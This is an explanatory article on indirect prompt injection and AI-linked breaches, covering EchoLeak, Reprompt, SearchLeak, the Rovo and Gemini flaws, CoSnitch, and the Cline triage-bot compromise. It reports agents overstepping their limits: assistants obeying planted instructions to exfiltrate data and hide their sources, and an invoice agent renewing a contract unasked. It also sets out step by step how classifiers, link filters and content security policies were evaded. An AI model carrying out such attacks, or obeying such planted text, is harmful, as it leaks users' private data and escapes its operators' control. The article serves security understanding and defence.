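# How indirect prompt injection and sensitive-data exposure link AI systems to cybersecurity breaches

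## How an AI assistant can be made to leak data

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text. An attacker places instructions in something the software will read, such as an email, a web page or a bug report, and the model follows them as though they came from the user. If the software can also open private files and send data out, the attacker can use it to steal the files' contents.

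The companies that supply, host and train AI systems face a more familiar risk, because they store their customers' prompts and datasets as well as credentials (the passwords, API keys and access tokens that give access to a system). An intruder who reaches that store can steal its contents without tricking an assistant.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next token. An assistant is a program built around such a model. The program may give the model tools, which are functions the model can trigger by writing a request, for example to search files or fetch a web page. An AI system that acts through tools is called an agent. Before each reply, the program builds a single string from the developer's instructions, the user's request, any documents found by a search and the results of any tools the model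 has used, then feeds that string to the model.

A conversation with a chat model is therefore "still just a sequence of tokens", according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers. Special marker tokens in the sequence show where one speaker stops and another starts. The model learned what these markers mean in training. The choice of markers is fairly arbitrary. Two chat models built from the same base model use different ones, and either would do far worse with the wrong ones. If the programmer leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

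OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss, a family of models that others can run themselves, shows the full string of text the model processes in an exchange about the weather in San Francisco. The string starts with a system message, which holds basic settings such as the current date. The developer's list of tools, the user's question, the model's request to a weather function and the function's answer (sunny, 20 degrees) follow, each preceded by a marker that names its role. If instructions conflict, the documentation gives system text the highest priority, followed by the developer, the user, the assistant and tool results. A command inside a web page arrives as a tool result, so conflicting instructions from any other role should override it.

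But only the model's training makes it follow that ranking. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares this problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command in SQL, a language for querying databases, into, say, a web form. Programmers can stop this with parameterised queries, which prevent the database engine from treating the form's contents as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because they do not process instructions and data differently.

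Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe two ways a model might resist a planted command. It might identify the text as coming from a web page and ignore any command in it, however the attacker phrased it. Or it might recognise a common attack from its training, such as a request for a file of passwords, but then an unfamiliar attack could get through. They think current defences rely mostly on recognising familiar attacks. They also cite studies in which researchers moved instructions from one role to another and the output often stayed the same, though they concede that the output alone doesn't show why. The model may have mistaken who was speaking, or it may have identified the speaker correctly and disregarded which roles take priority.

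### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in September 2022. He named it after SQL injection because both mix trusted and untrusted content (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*).

In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and tells a chatbot to ignore its earlier instructions, hoping to get something out of it that the developer did not intend. Indirect prompt injection targets the user, and the attacker may never interact with the AI system. David C gives the example of a recruitment tool that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line of text in their CV ordering the model to approve it for interview. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) points out that one planted text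 can reach every user whose application retrieves it.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) first described indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier research had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues argued that the line between data and instructions blurs once an application retrieves outside text, and they tested this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they built around GPT-4. Bing Chat's sidebar in the Edge browser could read the page a user had open, and they found that text hidden from the user on that page could steer it. They also listed other ways to deliver an injection, such as sending it by email, planting it in public code, or getting a user to copy and paste it, and noted that a short injection could make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. They thought attacks might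 also become possible on personal assistants that read email, have access to personal data and can send messages.

Injection differs from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do something it was trained to refuse, though people often confuse the two. They can occur together, but a data thief may not need a jailbreak. Assistants routinely search mailboxes and open links, and Brodt and colleagues note that injection alone may be enough when the planted instructions require only actions the model would perform anyway.

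### A planted email and the lethal trifecta

In an invented example, Ruth manages the office of a small engineering firm and asks an AI assistant each morning to summarise the overnight mail. The assistant can read her inbox, search the firm's shared drive and fetch web pages.

1. An attacker who knows nothing but Ruth's address sends her what looks like a supplier's newsletter. Under the visible text, in white on white, are instructions to find the firm's salary file and then fetch a page from the attacker's website, with the contents of the file added to the end of the page's address.
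2. Ruth asks for her summary. The program collects the new emails and puts their text, hidden lines included, into the model's input.
3. The model treats the hidden lines as part of the job and calls the file search. The drive returns the salary file, because Ruth has permission to open it.
4. The model requests the attacker's page. It does not matter what the page contains. The web server keeps a log of every address that visitors request, and the log now has the salaries in it.
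5. Ruth reads a summary of her mail which mentions, correctly, a newsletter from a supplier.

The fourth step is exfiltration, moving data out of a system to a place the attacker controls. Any one attempt might fail because, as Willison stresses, these systems do not do exactly the same thing every time, but the attacker can easily resend the email.

An AI agent can be made to leak data when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outward. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta.

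Suppose first that the assistant reads mail only from Ruth's colleagues. It can still reach the salaries and the web, but the newsletter containing the attacker's instructions never enters the model's input. However, Ruth gets no summaries of mail from customers or suppliers, which were probably why she wanted an assistant. An attacker who took over a colleague's account could also still send the assistant instructions.

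If the assistant reads the newsletter but has no access to private data, it follows the planted instruction to search for a salary file and finds nothing. Removing that access takes more than disconnecting the shared drive, because the rest of the overnight mail is also private and a planted instruction could ask for that instead.

Finally, suppose the assistant can again read its files and mail from strangers, but it cannot fetch web pages, and Ruth must approve anything it sends. The model may still follow the injected order and open the salary file, but it then has no way to send the salaries out, though they might appear in Ruth's own summary. According to Willison, vendors usually repair such flaws by closing the particular route that a researcher has found. Finding every route is difficult, though, because an image that the assistant loads from the web, or a link that Ruth clicks, can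 carry data in its address just as a page request does.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a rule for developers that an agent working without human supervision should have at most two of the three properties within one session. Meta defines the third property more broadly than Willison does, to include any action that changes something as well as any outward message. This makes sense because an attacker who got Ruth's assistant to delete her inbox would do harm without receiving any data. Meta also acknowledges that a user may click through a warning without reading it, and that some agents run in the background, where asking a person to approve each step defeats the purpose.

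### Why access control does not stop it

Most organisations already control who may open which file, and in Ruth's case those controls worked as designed. The drive allowed access to the salary file because Ruth's account had permission to read it, and the network let her assistant fetch a web page, as it does many times a day. McKerchar points out in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, that a hijacked agent has all of its user's permissions and that the user doesn't see the attack.

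Computer scientists call this a confused deputy problem, after a story in Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, offered users a compiler, a program that turns code into something the machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records with debugging output.

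The user did not have permission to overwrite that file, but Hardy's compiler did, and it had no way to signal to the operating system that it was acting for the user in this case. Ruth's assistant is in much the same position, except that it uses Ruth's authority for a stranger's purpose, whereas the compiler used its own.

Hardy's remedy was to tie permission to the request. The user would have to give the compiler the right to write to the chosen file, so a user without that right could not make the compiler write there. David C doubts that such a simple fix will work for language models, which he calls "inherently confusable", because a model cannot reliably distinguish between the parties it is acting for. He recommends that designers assume the confusion will happen and limit the damage with controls outside the model.

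The same gap can appear without an attacker. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice-processing agent that notices a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, but nobody asked the agent to commit the company to a contract. A valid credential lets the agent reach the payment system but does not establish whether the payment was part of its task.

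### Vulnerabilities and breaches

Most of what the public hears about prompt injection concerns vulnerabilities, which are flaws that someone could exploit, rather than breaches, in which someone gained unauthorised access to systems or data. Willison's list of products in which researchers had reported this kind of data theft has seventeen entries from April 2023 to June 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot (through a flaw named EchoLeak). The vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly.

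A researcher's demonstration shows that data could have been stolen, but not how many people, if any, were affected. A lack of known victims is only modestly reassuring when the user sees a normal summary, because they may not notice the attack.

David C worries that a wave of breaches like those caused by SQL injection may follow if developers build language models into most applications without designing for prompt injection. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, and the attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites used databases and few of their owners had dealt with the flaw. His forecast rests on this analogy, though he warns against taking it too far.

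### Three links between AI systems and breaches

An attacker can make an AI assistant leak data by putting hostile text where the assistant will read it. Any data the assistant can access is at risk.

Thieves can also take data from AI suppliers, meaning any company or project that provides models, hosting, software or training data to those who deploy AI. A prompt may contain a contract, source code or a password, and it often passes through several firms on its way to the machine that runs the model. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes an experiment by the security company Dragos, which put fake credentials into prompts and found signs of compromise at at least three companies that host models. The weak point in such thefts is the storage or log where the text ends up, rather than the model's inability to tell instructions from data.

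Attackers can use what they steal or alter in one place to compromise other AI systems. A credential stolen from a supplier may give access to its customers' accounts, a tampered tool runs wherever people install it, and altered training data can give a model hidden behaviour (data poisoning). A single attack may combine these methods. For example, if a planted instruction gets an agent to reveal the credential a company uses to publish its software, the attacker can release an altered version, which other companies' agents may then run.

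## EchoLeak: how one email could draw data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak is a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant sold to organisations for use with Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft office software. An attacker could send an employee an email, and when the employee later asked Copilot a question, its answer could carry private data to the attacker's server without the employee clicking on anything. Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Its number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711.

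There are two main accounts of EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the attack on behalf of the team that discovered it. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a later case study from George Washington University, worked from public documents and did not reproduce the attack. Their paper is useful for its timeline and comparison of safeguards, but it doesn't independently confirm that the attack worked.

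### How the email reached the model

Only an organisation's own employees can type instructions into its Copilot, but a stranger can get text into the model's input by emailing an employee. When Copilot looks for material to answer an employee's question, it searches their mailbox, files and Teams chats, and the organisation's internal websites. Ordinary email security was unlikely to stop the EchoLeak email, because it contained text and no malware. Reddy and Gujral assume that a spam filter would deliver it.

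Copilot still had to retrieve this email from a full mailbox. Microsoft has not published how Copilot's search works, so Ravia reasons from a common design. In that design, the software turns each passage of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages on similar subjects get similar numbers, and the software fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the user's question. A short email about parking, for example, would come up only when the user asked about parking.

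Aim Labs therefore wrote one long email, expecting the software to split it into pieces and index each one separately. Each part began as a guide to a different office subject, such as staff onboarding or leave of absence, and then repeated the same instructions. In the demonstration, questions on various topics made Copilot retrieve the email. Ravia does not say how often this worked.

The team had also considered misspelling the text at random, for example by replacing an s with a 5. A language model can usually still read such text, but the text's embedding changes. With an OpenAI embedding model, they found that the similarity between a text and its misspelled copy could fall to 0.7, where identical texts score 1. That was lower than the score for two phrases, one about greeting cards and the other about the philosophy of science. They did not know which embedding model Microsoft used,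 so they could not tune this trick for Copilot, but the long email was enough without it.

Microsoft also used a classifier, a program trained to recognise prompt injections and block them before they reach the language model. Aim Labs got past it by wording the instructions as if they were meant for the email's human recipient and never mentioning AI, assistants or Copilot. A classifier can catch an injection only if its wording differs from that of normal correspondence, and people at work constantly email each other to ask for information. Ravia adds that there are few good collections of real injections to train a classifier on. Ye and colleagues' worry about defences that rely on recognising familiar attacks applies here.

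Once the email got past the classifier, it was included in the model's input alongside the organisation's own documents. The email contained a request for the most sensitive information in that input. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. It is another case of the confused deputy problem.

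The attacker could get anything in the model's input, including the chat history, any documents Copilot had fetched, and details such as the user's name. This does not include everything the employee has permission to open. Reddy and Gujral write that the email could make Copilot open internal files and send out their contents. The instruction Ravia quotes is narrower. It only tells Copilot to select from what is already in its input, so what leaked would depend partly on what the employee had asked about.

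### How the data left

Copilot could not contact the attacker's server itself, unlike the assistant in Ruth's office, which could fetch web pages. Aim Labs had to get the employee's browser to contact it.

Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation marks to create headings, links and pictures. A Markdown link usually has the visible words next to the web address. The researchers first had Copilot write a link for the employee to click, with the address of their own server followed by the stolen data.

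Microsoft had anticipated this, and its filter removed links to outside websites before the employee saw the answer. But Markdown also allows a writer to put a label next to the visible words and give the address elsewhere in the text, like a footnote. The filter did not recognise links in this form, so they stayed in the answer. To catch them, it needed to interpret Markdown in the same way as the program that displayed the answer.

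The attack still needed a click at this point, and an employee might well ignore a strange link, so Aim Labs replaced the link with an image. Markdown uses almost the same syntax for images and links, but the browser requests an image as soon as it displays the answer, and that request sends out the stolen data in the image's address. Microsoft's software removed external images as well as links, but the footnote form got past it again.

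The browser then refused to send the request because of the page's content security policy, which lists the sites from which the browser may load images and other material. Copilot's list for images had more than two dozen entries, mostly Microsoft services such as Bing, SharePoint and Teams, and did not include the attacker's server.

A list like this keeps data in only if the sites on it do not forward requests to other sites. The researchers looked for a permitted service that did. SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, had a suitable feature, but the employee would first have to accept an invitation to a site run by the attacker. Teams had an address that would fetch content from any other web address included in the request, and it required no invitation. The employee's browser therefore requested an image from Teams, which the policy allowed, and a Teams server then contacted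 the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address. The policy could not block that last step because it controls the browser, not Microsoft's servers.

Copilot normally lists the sources behind an answer, which might have led the employee to the odd email. To prevent this, Aim Labs, citing compliance, instructed the "recipient" never to refer to the message, and Copilot left it out. The planted instruction could change the list because the model selected which sources to mention. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have noticed only what looked like a broken image.

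### The fix and the evidence of misuse

Reddy and Gujral date Microsoft's first repairs to April 2025 and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reported that Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw.

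Microsoft's exact changes are less clear. The public entry, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes the flaw in one sentence and does not explain the fix. Reddy and Gujral say that Copilot now strips footnote-style links and embedded images from incoming external content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages.

Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical. Its score in the US National Vulnerability Database was 7.5. Both scores reflect that an attacker could easily exploit the flaw over a network, without an account or any action by the user. Microsoft's score also included effects beyond Copilot and some potential for altering data, which the database's score did not.

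There is no evidence that anyone used EchoLeak maliciously. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded exploitation as "none" three days after the disclosure, and according to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. Microsoft's assurance is probably better evidence than a lack of complaints from employees would be, because any stolen data would have passed through Microsoft's own Teams service. On this evidence, EchoLeak was a vulnerability that researchers demonstrated and Microsoft fixed, not a breach.

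Ravia calls EchoLeak the first "zero-click" flaw in a major AI application. The term is fair in that the employee never has to click, though they do have to ask Copilot something that brings up the email. Aim Security sells protection against this kind of attack, so it had reason to stress EchoLeak's novelty. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a post named after Ravia's report, described EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Aim Labs mainly added a way to carry out the attack without the user's help and get past several safeguards in a widely used product.

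### What recurred in 2026

Researchers reported similar flaws in several assistants over the following year. In most of them the attacker used a link instead of an email.

Many AI websites let a link carry a prompt. The prompt goes in a parameter, a part of the web address that passes information to the page, and the site enters it as if the user had typed it. This makes useful prompts easy to share, but an attacker can also write the prompt, and the victim may click the link without reading a long address that starts with a genuine Microsoft domain.

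The data-security company Varonis used this in an attack on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for consumers. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes how one click started the attacker's prompt in a session where the victim was already logged in. Copilot could open web addresses, so this time it could contact the attacker's server directly. Microsoft had limited that ability, so Copilot usually needed a reason to open an address and might remove sensitive data from the address first. The researchers supplied a pretext and told Copilot to do everything twice. In their test with a made-up secret phrase, Copilot removed the phrase from the first request but left it in the second. The check applied only to the first attempt, and Varonis guesses that Microsoft designed it that way to keep Copilot fast.

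The attacker's server could answer each request with a further instruction, such as one asking for the user's location and then another asking for a summary of their last conversation. Inspecting the original link would not reveal these later instructions. The attack continued even after the user closed the chat, and Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reported that the researchers extracted the target's name, location and details of events from their chat history. Microsoft fixed the flaw in January 2026. Varonis said at the time that the enterprise product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, was not affected.

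A flaw in Google's Gemini, also reported in January 2026, is closer to EchoLeak. Researchers at the security company Miggo put instructions in the description of a calendar invitation. When the invitee asked Gemini about their schedule, Gemini summarised their private meetings and wrote the summary into a new calendar event, which the attacker could read under many organisations' calendar settings. The attack needed no web link or image because the calendar both delivered the instructions and returned the data. Google fixed the flaw after Miggo reported it.

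In June 2026 Varonis showed that the technique from Reprompt worked on Microsoft 365 Copilot after all, which surprised its researchers. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot's enterprise search, which covers a user's email, calendar and company files. The victim clicked a link containing a prompt that instructed Copilot to find an email and put its title into the address of an image. Email titles can be sensitive because login codes often arrive in them.

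Microsoft's safeguard against this differed from the one in EchoLeak. When Copilot finished an answer, the software wrapped it in formatting that makes a browser show image code as plain text instead of loading the image. But Copilot's answers appear on screen as the model writes them, so the browser requested the image as soon as its code appeared, before the software had wrapped the answer.

The page also had a content security policy, which again did not permit the attacker's server but did permit Bing. Bing lets users search with a picture by supplying the picture's web address, and Bing's servers then fetch the picture. The researchers gave it an address on their own server with the email title in it, so Bing's request carried the title to them. Teams had served the same purpose in EchoLeak, and Bing was already on the list of permitted sites that Aim Labs published in 2025.

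Microsoft patched SearchLeak and rated it critical, but The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) notes that Microsoft gave it a numerical score of only 6.5, while the National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft had scored EchoLeak higher than the database did.

Two flaws in Rovo, the AI assistant of the software company Atlassian, followed in August. Rovo works across Jira, where teams track tasks, and Confluence, where they keep documents, and an organisation can connect it to Slack, Google Workspace and dozens of other services. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes another attack through a link. The researchers sent the data out through Rovo's research agent, which can visit websites in several steps without the user's involvement. They met few obstacles and did not need the repeated requests they had used on Copilot.

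Part of Varonis's account of what Rovo could reach comes from a list that Rovo produced when asked. This is weak evidence, since a model can be wrong about its own access. The demonstrations are more convincing because the researchers extracted Confluence pages, Jira tickets and SharePoint content that contained personal data, according to SecurityWeek. Atlassian fixed the flaw before Varonis published it.

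The security company PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes the other Rovo flaw. Instructions hidden in content that Rovo read made it send out Jira tickets and Confluence documents by opening a web address. No one had to approve the request. The attack also worked when the organisation had switched off Rovo's web search, because the tool that opens addresses remained available. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this claim comes from PromptArmor alone, and it did not confirm a later fix.

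Microsoft patched another flaw in Copilot Personal on 18 August 2026. Varonis had reported it in December 2025, according to its *CoSnitch* (2026). An undocumented parameter made the prompt in a link run as soon as the page loaded, and that prompt could search Gmail, Google Drive and other accounts the user had connected. Varonis learned of the parameter by repeatedly asking Copilot why such an attack was impossible. Varonis saw no sign that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

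| Flaw | Entry point | Data reached | Way out | User action needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot (June 2025) | Email | Chat history and company data in the model's input | Image request passed on by Teams | A question to Copilot |
| Reprompt, Copilot Personal (January 2026) | Prompt in a link | Personal details and chat history | Copilot opens a web address | One click |
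| Gemini calendar flaw (January 2026) | Calendar invitation | Private meetings | New calendar event | A question about the schedule |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot (June 2026) | Prompt in a link | Email, calendar and company files | Image request passed on by Bing | One click |
| PromptArmor's Rovo flaw (August 2026) | File or other content | Jira tickets and Confluence documents | Rovo opens a web address | Use of Rovo on the content, no approval |
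| RovoBlast, Atlassian Rovo (August 2026) | Prompt in a link | Jira, Confluence and SharePoint content | Rovo's research agent | One click |
| CoSnitch, Copilot Personal (August 2026) | Prompt in a link | Connected email, files and calendar | Copilot opens a web address | One click |

In attacks that use links, the attacker's text reaches the model as the user's own message. A model could in principle learn to ignore commands in a retrieved email, as in EchoLeak, but even one that always ranked its instructions correctly would treat text from a link as coming from the user. The surrounding software has to prevent this. It could, for example, show the user the text and wait for them to press a key before sending it.

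### What closing one way out achieves

Each of these attacks needed several steps to work. Microsoft could have stopped the version of EchoLeak that Aim Labs demonstrated by correcting either the link filter or the Teams address, and Varonis says that every part of SearchLeak was necessary. Blocking one route for data to leave is therefore useful even if the model would still follow planted instructions, because the attacker then has to find another, and finding one took Aim Labs some tedious searching. A repair on the supplier's servers also protects all customers at once.

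But there is often another route. EchoLeak and SearchLeak affected the same product a year apart, and in both cases a Microsoft service on the list of permitted sites passed data to a server that was not on the list. Whatever Microsoft did about Teams in 2025, it evidently either did not check every other permitted service for the same behaviour or missed Bing when it did. Varonis now advises security teams to treat any listed site that fetches addresses supplied by users as a possible leak. This is more useful than blocking one address because it also covers services that no researcher has abused yet.

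Customers also cannot easily tell whether an assistant can communicate outward. An administrator who switched off web search in Rovo might reasonably have thought this removed the third part of the lethal trifecta, but Rovo could still open a web address. In SearchLeak, as Varonis observes, the assistant had no direct internet access, and the data left through the user's browser and Bing. Whether data can get out therefore depends on what everything that handles the assistant's output can do, including the browser and any service the browser is allowed to contact.

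Blocking every route by which data could leave would still not prevent all harm. In CoSnitch, the researchers hid instructions in a web page and asked Copilot to summarise it. Copilot saved the instructions to its permanent memory of the user, where they would affect later conversations until the user deleted them, even if the user changed their password. Varonis used this to make Copilot describe a known vulnerability as posing no risk. An employee who believed that might leave the vulnerability unfixed, even though no data had reached the attacker.

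A vendor could instead keep outside text away from private data. Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak fails if Copilot never uses emails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. This seems right for EchoLeak itself, since the planted email would not enter the model's input during such a question. However, their table of defences marks the measure as failing against automatic exfiltration, though the table is theoretical and they ran no tests. The measure would also inconvenience an employee who wanted to compare a new supplier's quote with an internal budget.

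Customers can also reduce the amount of data an attacker could steal. Varonis advises organisations that use Rovo to disconnect services they do not need and to keep legal, personnel and financial records out of its reach. This limits the loss however an attacker gets data out, but it also means the assistant cannot help with those records.

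## Cline: from a GitHub issue to a tampered software release

In February 2026 an intruder published an altered version of Cline, an AI coding assistant. For about eight hours, anyone who installed Cline's command-line program also received a second AI agent they had not asked for. This was a breach, rather than only a vulnerability like EchoLeak and the flaws that followed it, because someone used Cline's credentials without permission and the altered software reached users.

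Most of what is known comes from two accounts. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), published eight days before the altered release, described a weakness Khan had found in Cline's automation. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), published a week after the release, gave Cline's own explanation. The accounts agree on how an attack could work, but how the intruder actually got the credential is less certain.

### A bot that sorted bug reports

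Cline is open source, and its developers keep the code on GitHub, a site where programmers store software and work on it together. Each GitHub project has a list of issues, which are bug reports and requests that anyone with an account can write. On 21 December 2025 Cline's developers gave Claude, Anthropic's language model, the job of triaging new issues, which means reading each one, deciding what it concerns and perhaps replying.

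The bot ran in GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's scripts, called workflows, on temporary machines. Whenever someone opened an issue, Cline's workflow started Claude with a prompt containing the issue's title. Claude could read and edit files, search the web and use a shell, a text interface for running any command on a machine. A setting in the workflow let any GitHub user trigger it.

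The issue title arrived in the same message as Cline's own instructions, so ranking message roles correctly would not have protected the model. It also would not have protected against the prompts that Varonis put into links.

Khan wrote an issue title that looked like an error message and included an instruction to install a helper tool before continuing. The tool's address appeared to belong to Cline's project but led to files in someone else's copy of it. GitHub allows this because changes made in a copy can be reached through an address under the original project. Claude would fetch the tool with npm, the standard program for installing JavaScript software. A package can contain a script that npm runs during installation, so the attacker's code would run before Claude could inspect it.

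Claude followed the injected instructions in all of Khan's tests, though he does not say how many he ran. He used his own copy of the project and his own Anthropic account. Rizwan accepts that the flaw was real, and writes that giving a model shell access while it reads strangers' text amounts to giving that access to every GitHub user.

### From the bot to the publishing credentials

Control of the triage machine gave an attacker little by itself. The machine was temporary, and the workflow could read Cline's code and write to issues but not change the code. The only secret directly within reach was the key Cline used for its paid access to Claude.

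The next step in the attack used the build cache. A build turns source code into the program that people install, and it needs many packages written by others. GitHub Actions can store these packages in a cache so that later builds don't have to download them again. All workflows that run on a project's main branch, the primary version of its code, share one cache, even if nobody set them up to use it. Cline's nightly workflow, which built a test version at about 2 a.m. UTC, took its packages from this cache.

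An attacker who controlled the triage bot could therefore reach the nightly build in four steps:

1. GitHub does not let a workflow overwrite a stored entry, and the bot lacked permission to delete one. But GitHub clears out the least recently used entries when a project's cache exceeds 10 GB, so the attacker fills the cache with junk until the genuine packages disappear.
2. The attacker stores altered packages under the names that the nightly workflow will look for. As Willison explains, Cline's workflows built these names from the operating system and a fingerprint of the project's list of packages. That list is public, so an outsider can work the names out.
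3. The nightly workflow starts, loads the altered packages and runs the attacker's code.
4. The code copies the publishing credentials, which the nightly workflow needs for its own work, and sends them to the attacker.

Until 20 November 2025, GitHub cleared oversized caches only once a day, which made the first step much harder. Cline added its bot a month after GitHub began clearing them immediately. Khan had also published Cacheract, a tool that automates the whole technique.

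The nightly workflow held three credentials that Cline used to publish test versions. Two were for the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, the stores that supply Cline's extension for code editors, and the third was for the npm registry, the public collection from which npm downloads packages. All three could also publish ordinary releases, because the two stores tie a credential to the publisher rather than to a single product, and Cline published test and ordinary versions on npm under one package name.

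Cline had protected its ordinary releases better. Their workflow did not use the cache, and Cline told Khan that a maintainer had to approve each release. But someone who stole the nightly credentials could bypass both precautions by publishing outside Cline's workflows.

### The release of 17 February

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the npm credential to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Cline later found the program itself byte-for-byte identical to the previous version. The intruder had changed the version number and added one line to the package's settings that made npm also install the latest version of OpenClaw. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated at 11:30. Deprecation warns people against using a version but leaves it in the registry, and Plate (2026) noted in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs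 OpenClaw* that the file was still available when he wrote.

OpenClaw is a popular open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can use the terminal and read the disk. Security companies disagreed about how dangerous its installation was. In *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, written for StepSecurity, Likhith (2026) warned that OpenClaw installs a persistent background service that would give an attacker lasting access. Plate, of Endor Labs, found that the altered release neither installed nor started that service. His account fits the added line better, since that line only installed the package. Likhith seems to describe what OpenClaw can do once a user has set it up. He also mentions a serious vulnerability in OpenClaw, but it affected versions older than 2026.1.29, and the altered release fetched the newest version available in mid-February.

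Likhith is also the source of the usual figure for the release's reach, about 4,000 downloads. The headline of LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which relays a post from another blog, presents this as a number of machines. Downloads are not a count of machines, because automated build systems and security scanners download packages too, and one machine can download the same package repeatedly. The download figure is plausible, since Plate counted 418,545 downloads of Cline over the thirty days to 17 February, or about 4,650 in an average eight hours. Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026), so the software did reach some machines, but nobody has published a count.

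Cline says that the intruder accessed no user data, and Plate thought the attack was more like a prank. But this outcome depended on the intruder's restraint, because the added line could have run any other command with the developer's permissions, and developers' computers often hold credentials and source code. Other AI tools also had tampered releases that year, including the AI gateway LiteLLM and a Claude Code extension that the code editor Cursor withdrew, as reported in Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026).

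Cline's extension for code editors, which the company says has been installed five million times, has far more users than the command-line program. Khan had been most worried about these users because many extensions update automatically. Cline checked every version of the extension published since 21 December against its own records and found no unauthorised releases.

### How the intruder got the credential

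Cline removed the bot on 9 February, within half an hour of Khan's post. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says that someone exploited the same flaw eight days after the disclosure. That cannot be right if it means the injection, because the bot was gone by then. On 17 February, the day of the release, the intruder needed only an npm credential that Cline had failed to revoke, and must have obtained it earlier.

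*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) provides the best evidence of how they did so. Bargury searched a public archive of GitHub activity after Cline announced the incident.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the triage bot | Rizwan |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately, then tries three more times to reach Cline by 7 February | Khan |
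| 2 January | Khan's test issues appear in a public copy of the project | Bargury |
| 28 January | An unknown account opens an issue with planted instructions on Cline's real project | Bargury |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly builds fail in an unusual way | Khan |
| 9 February | Khan publishes; Cline removes the bot and deletes the wrong npm credential | Rizwan |
| 10 February | An anonymous email tells Khan that the sender holds working credentials | Khan |
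| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked every credential | Khan |
| 17 February | Someone publishes version 2.3.0 | Rizwan |

The account that opened the issue on 28 January imitated the name of GitHub's automation, with a lowercase L in place of an i. It copied Cline's project and opened the issue twelve minutes later. Five minutes after that, the issue had been closed and retitled "user error". GitHub no longer shows the issue, but Bargury recovered the original title from the archive. The title closely followed Khan's test text and pointed to a package whose installation script would fetch and run further code.

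Khan had not yet published anything, but he confirmed to Bargury that he had tested the attack on a public copy of the project. Anyone watching his GitHub activity could have read the planted text. Khan later said that someone else had found his test and used it to attack Cline and obtain the credentials. His statement appears in Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw*, a summary of a report in The Register.

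The failed builds began three days after the planted issue appeared. They stopped in a clean-up step that produced no output, which almost never happens in normal use but does happen when Cacheract fails to install itself properly. Khan concluded that someone had poisoned the cache, perhaps with Cacheract, his own tool. At the time, he called the triage bot the most obvious entry point but was not sure the attacker had used it. The failures suggest that an outsider's files had reached the nightly workflow, but they do not prove that anyone stole the credentials from it.

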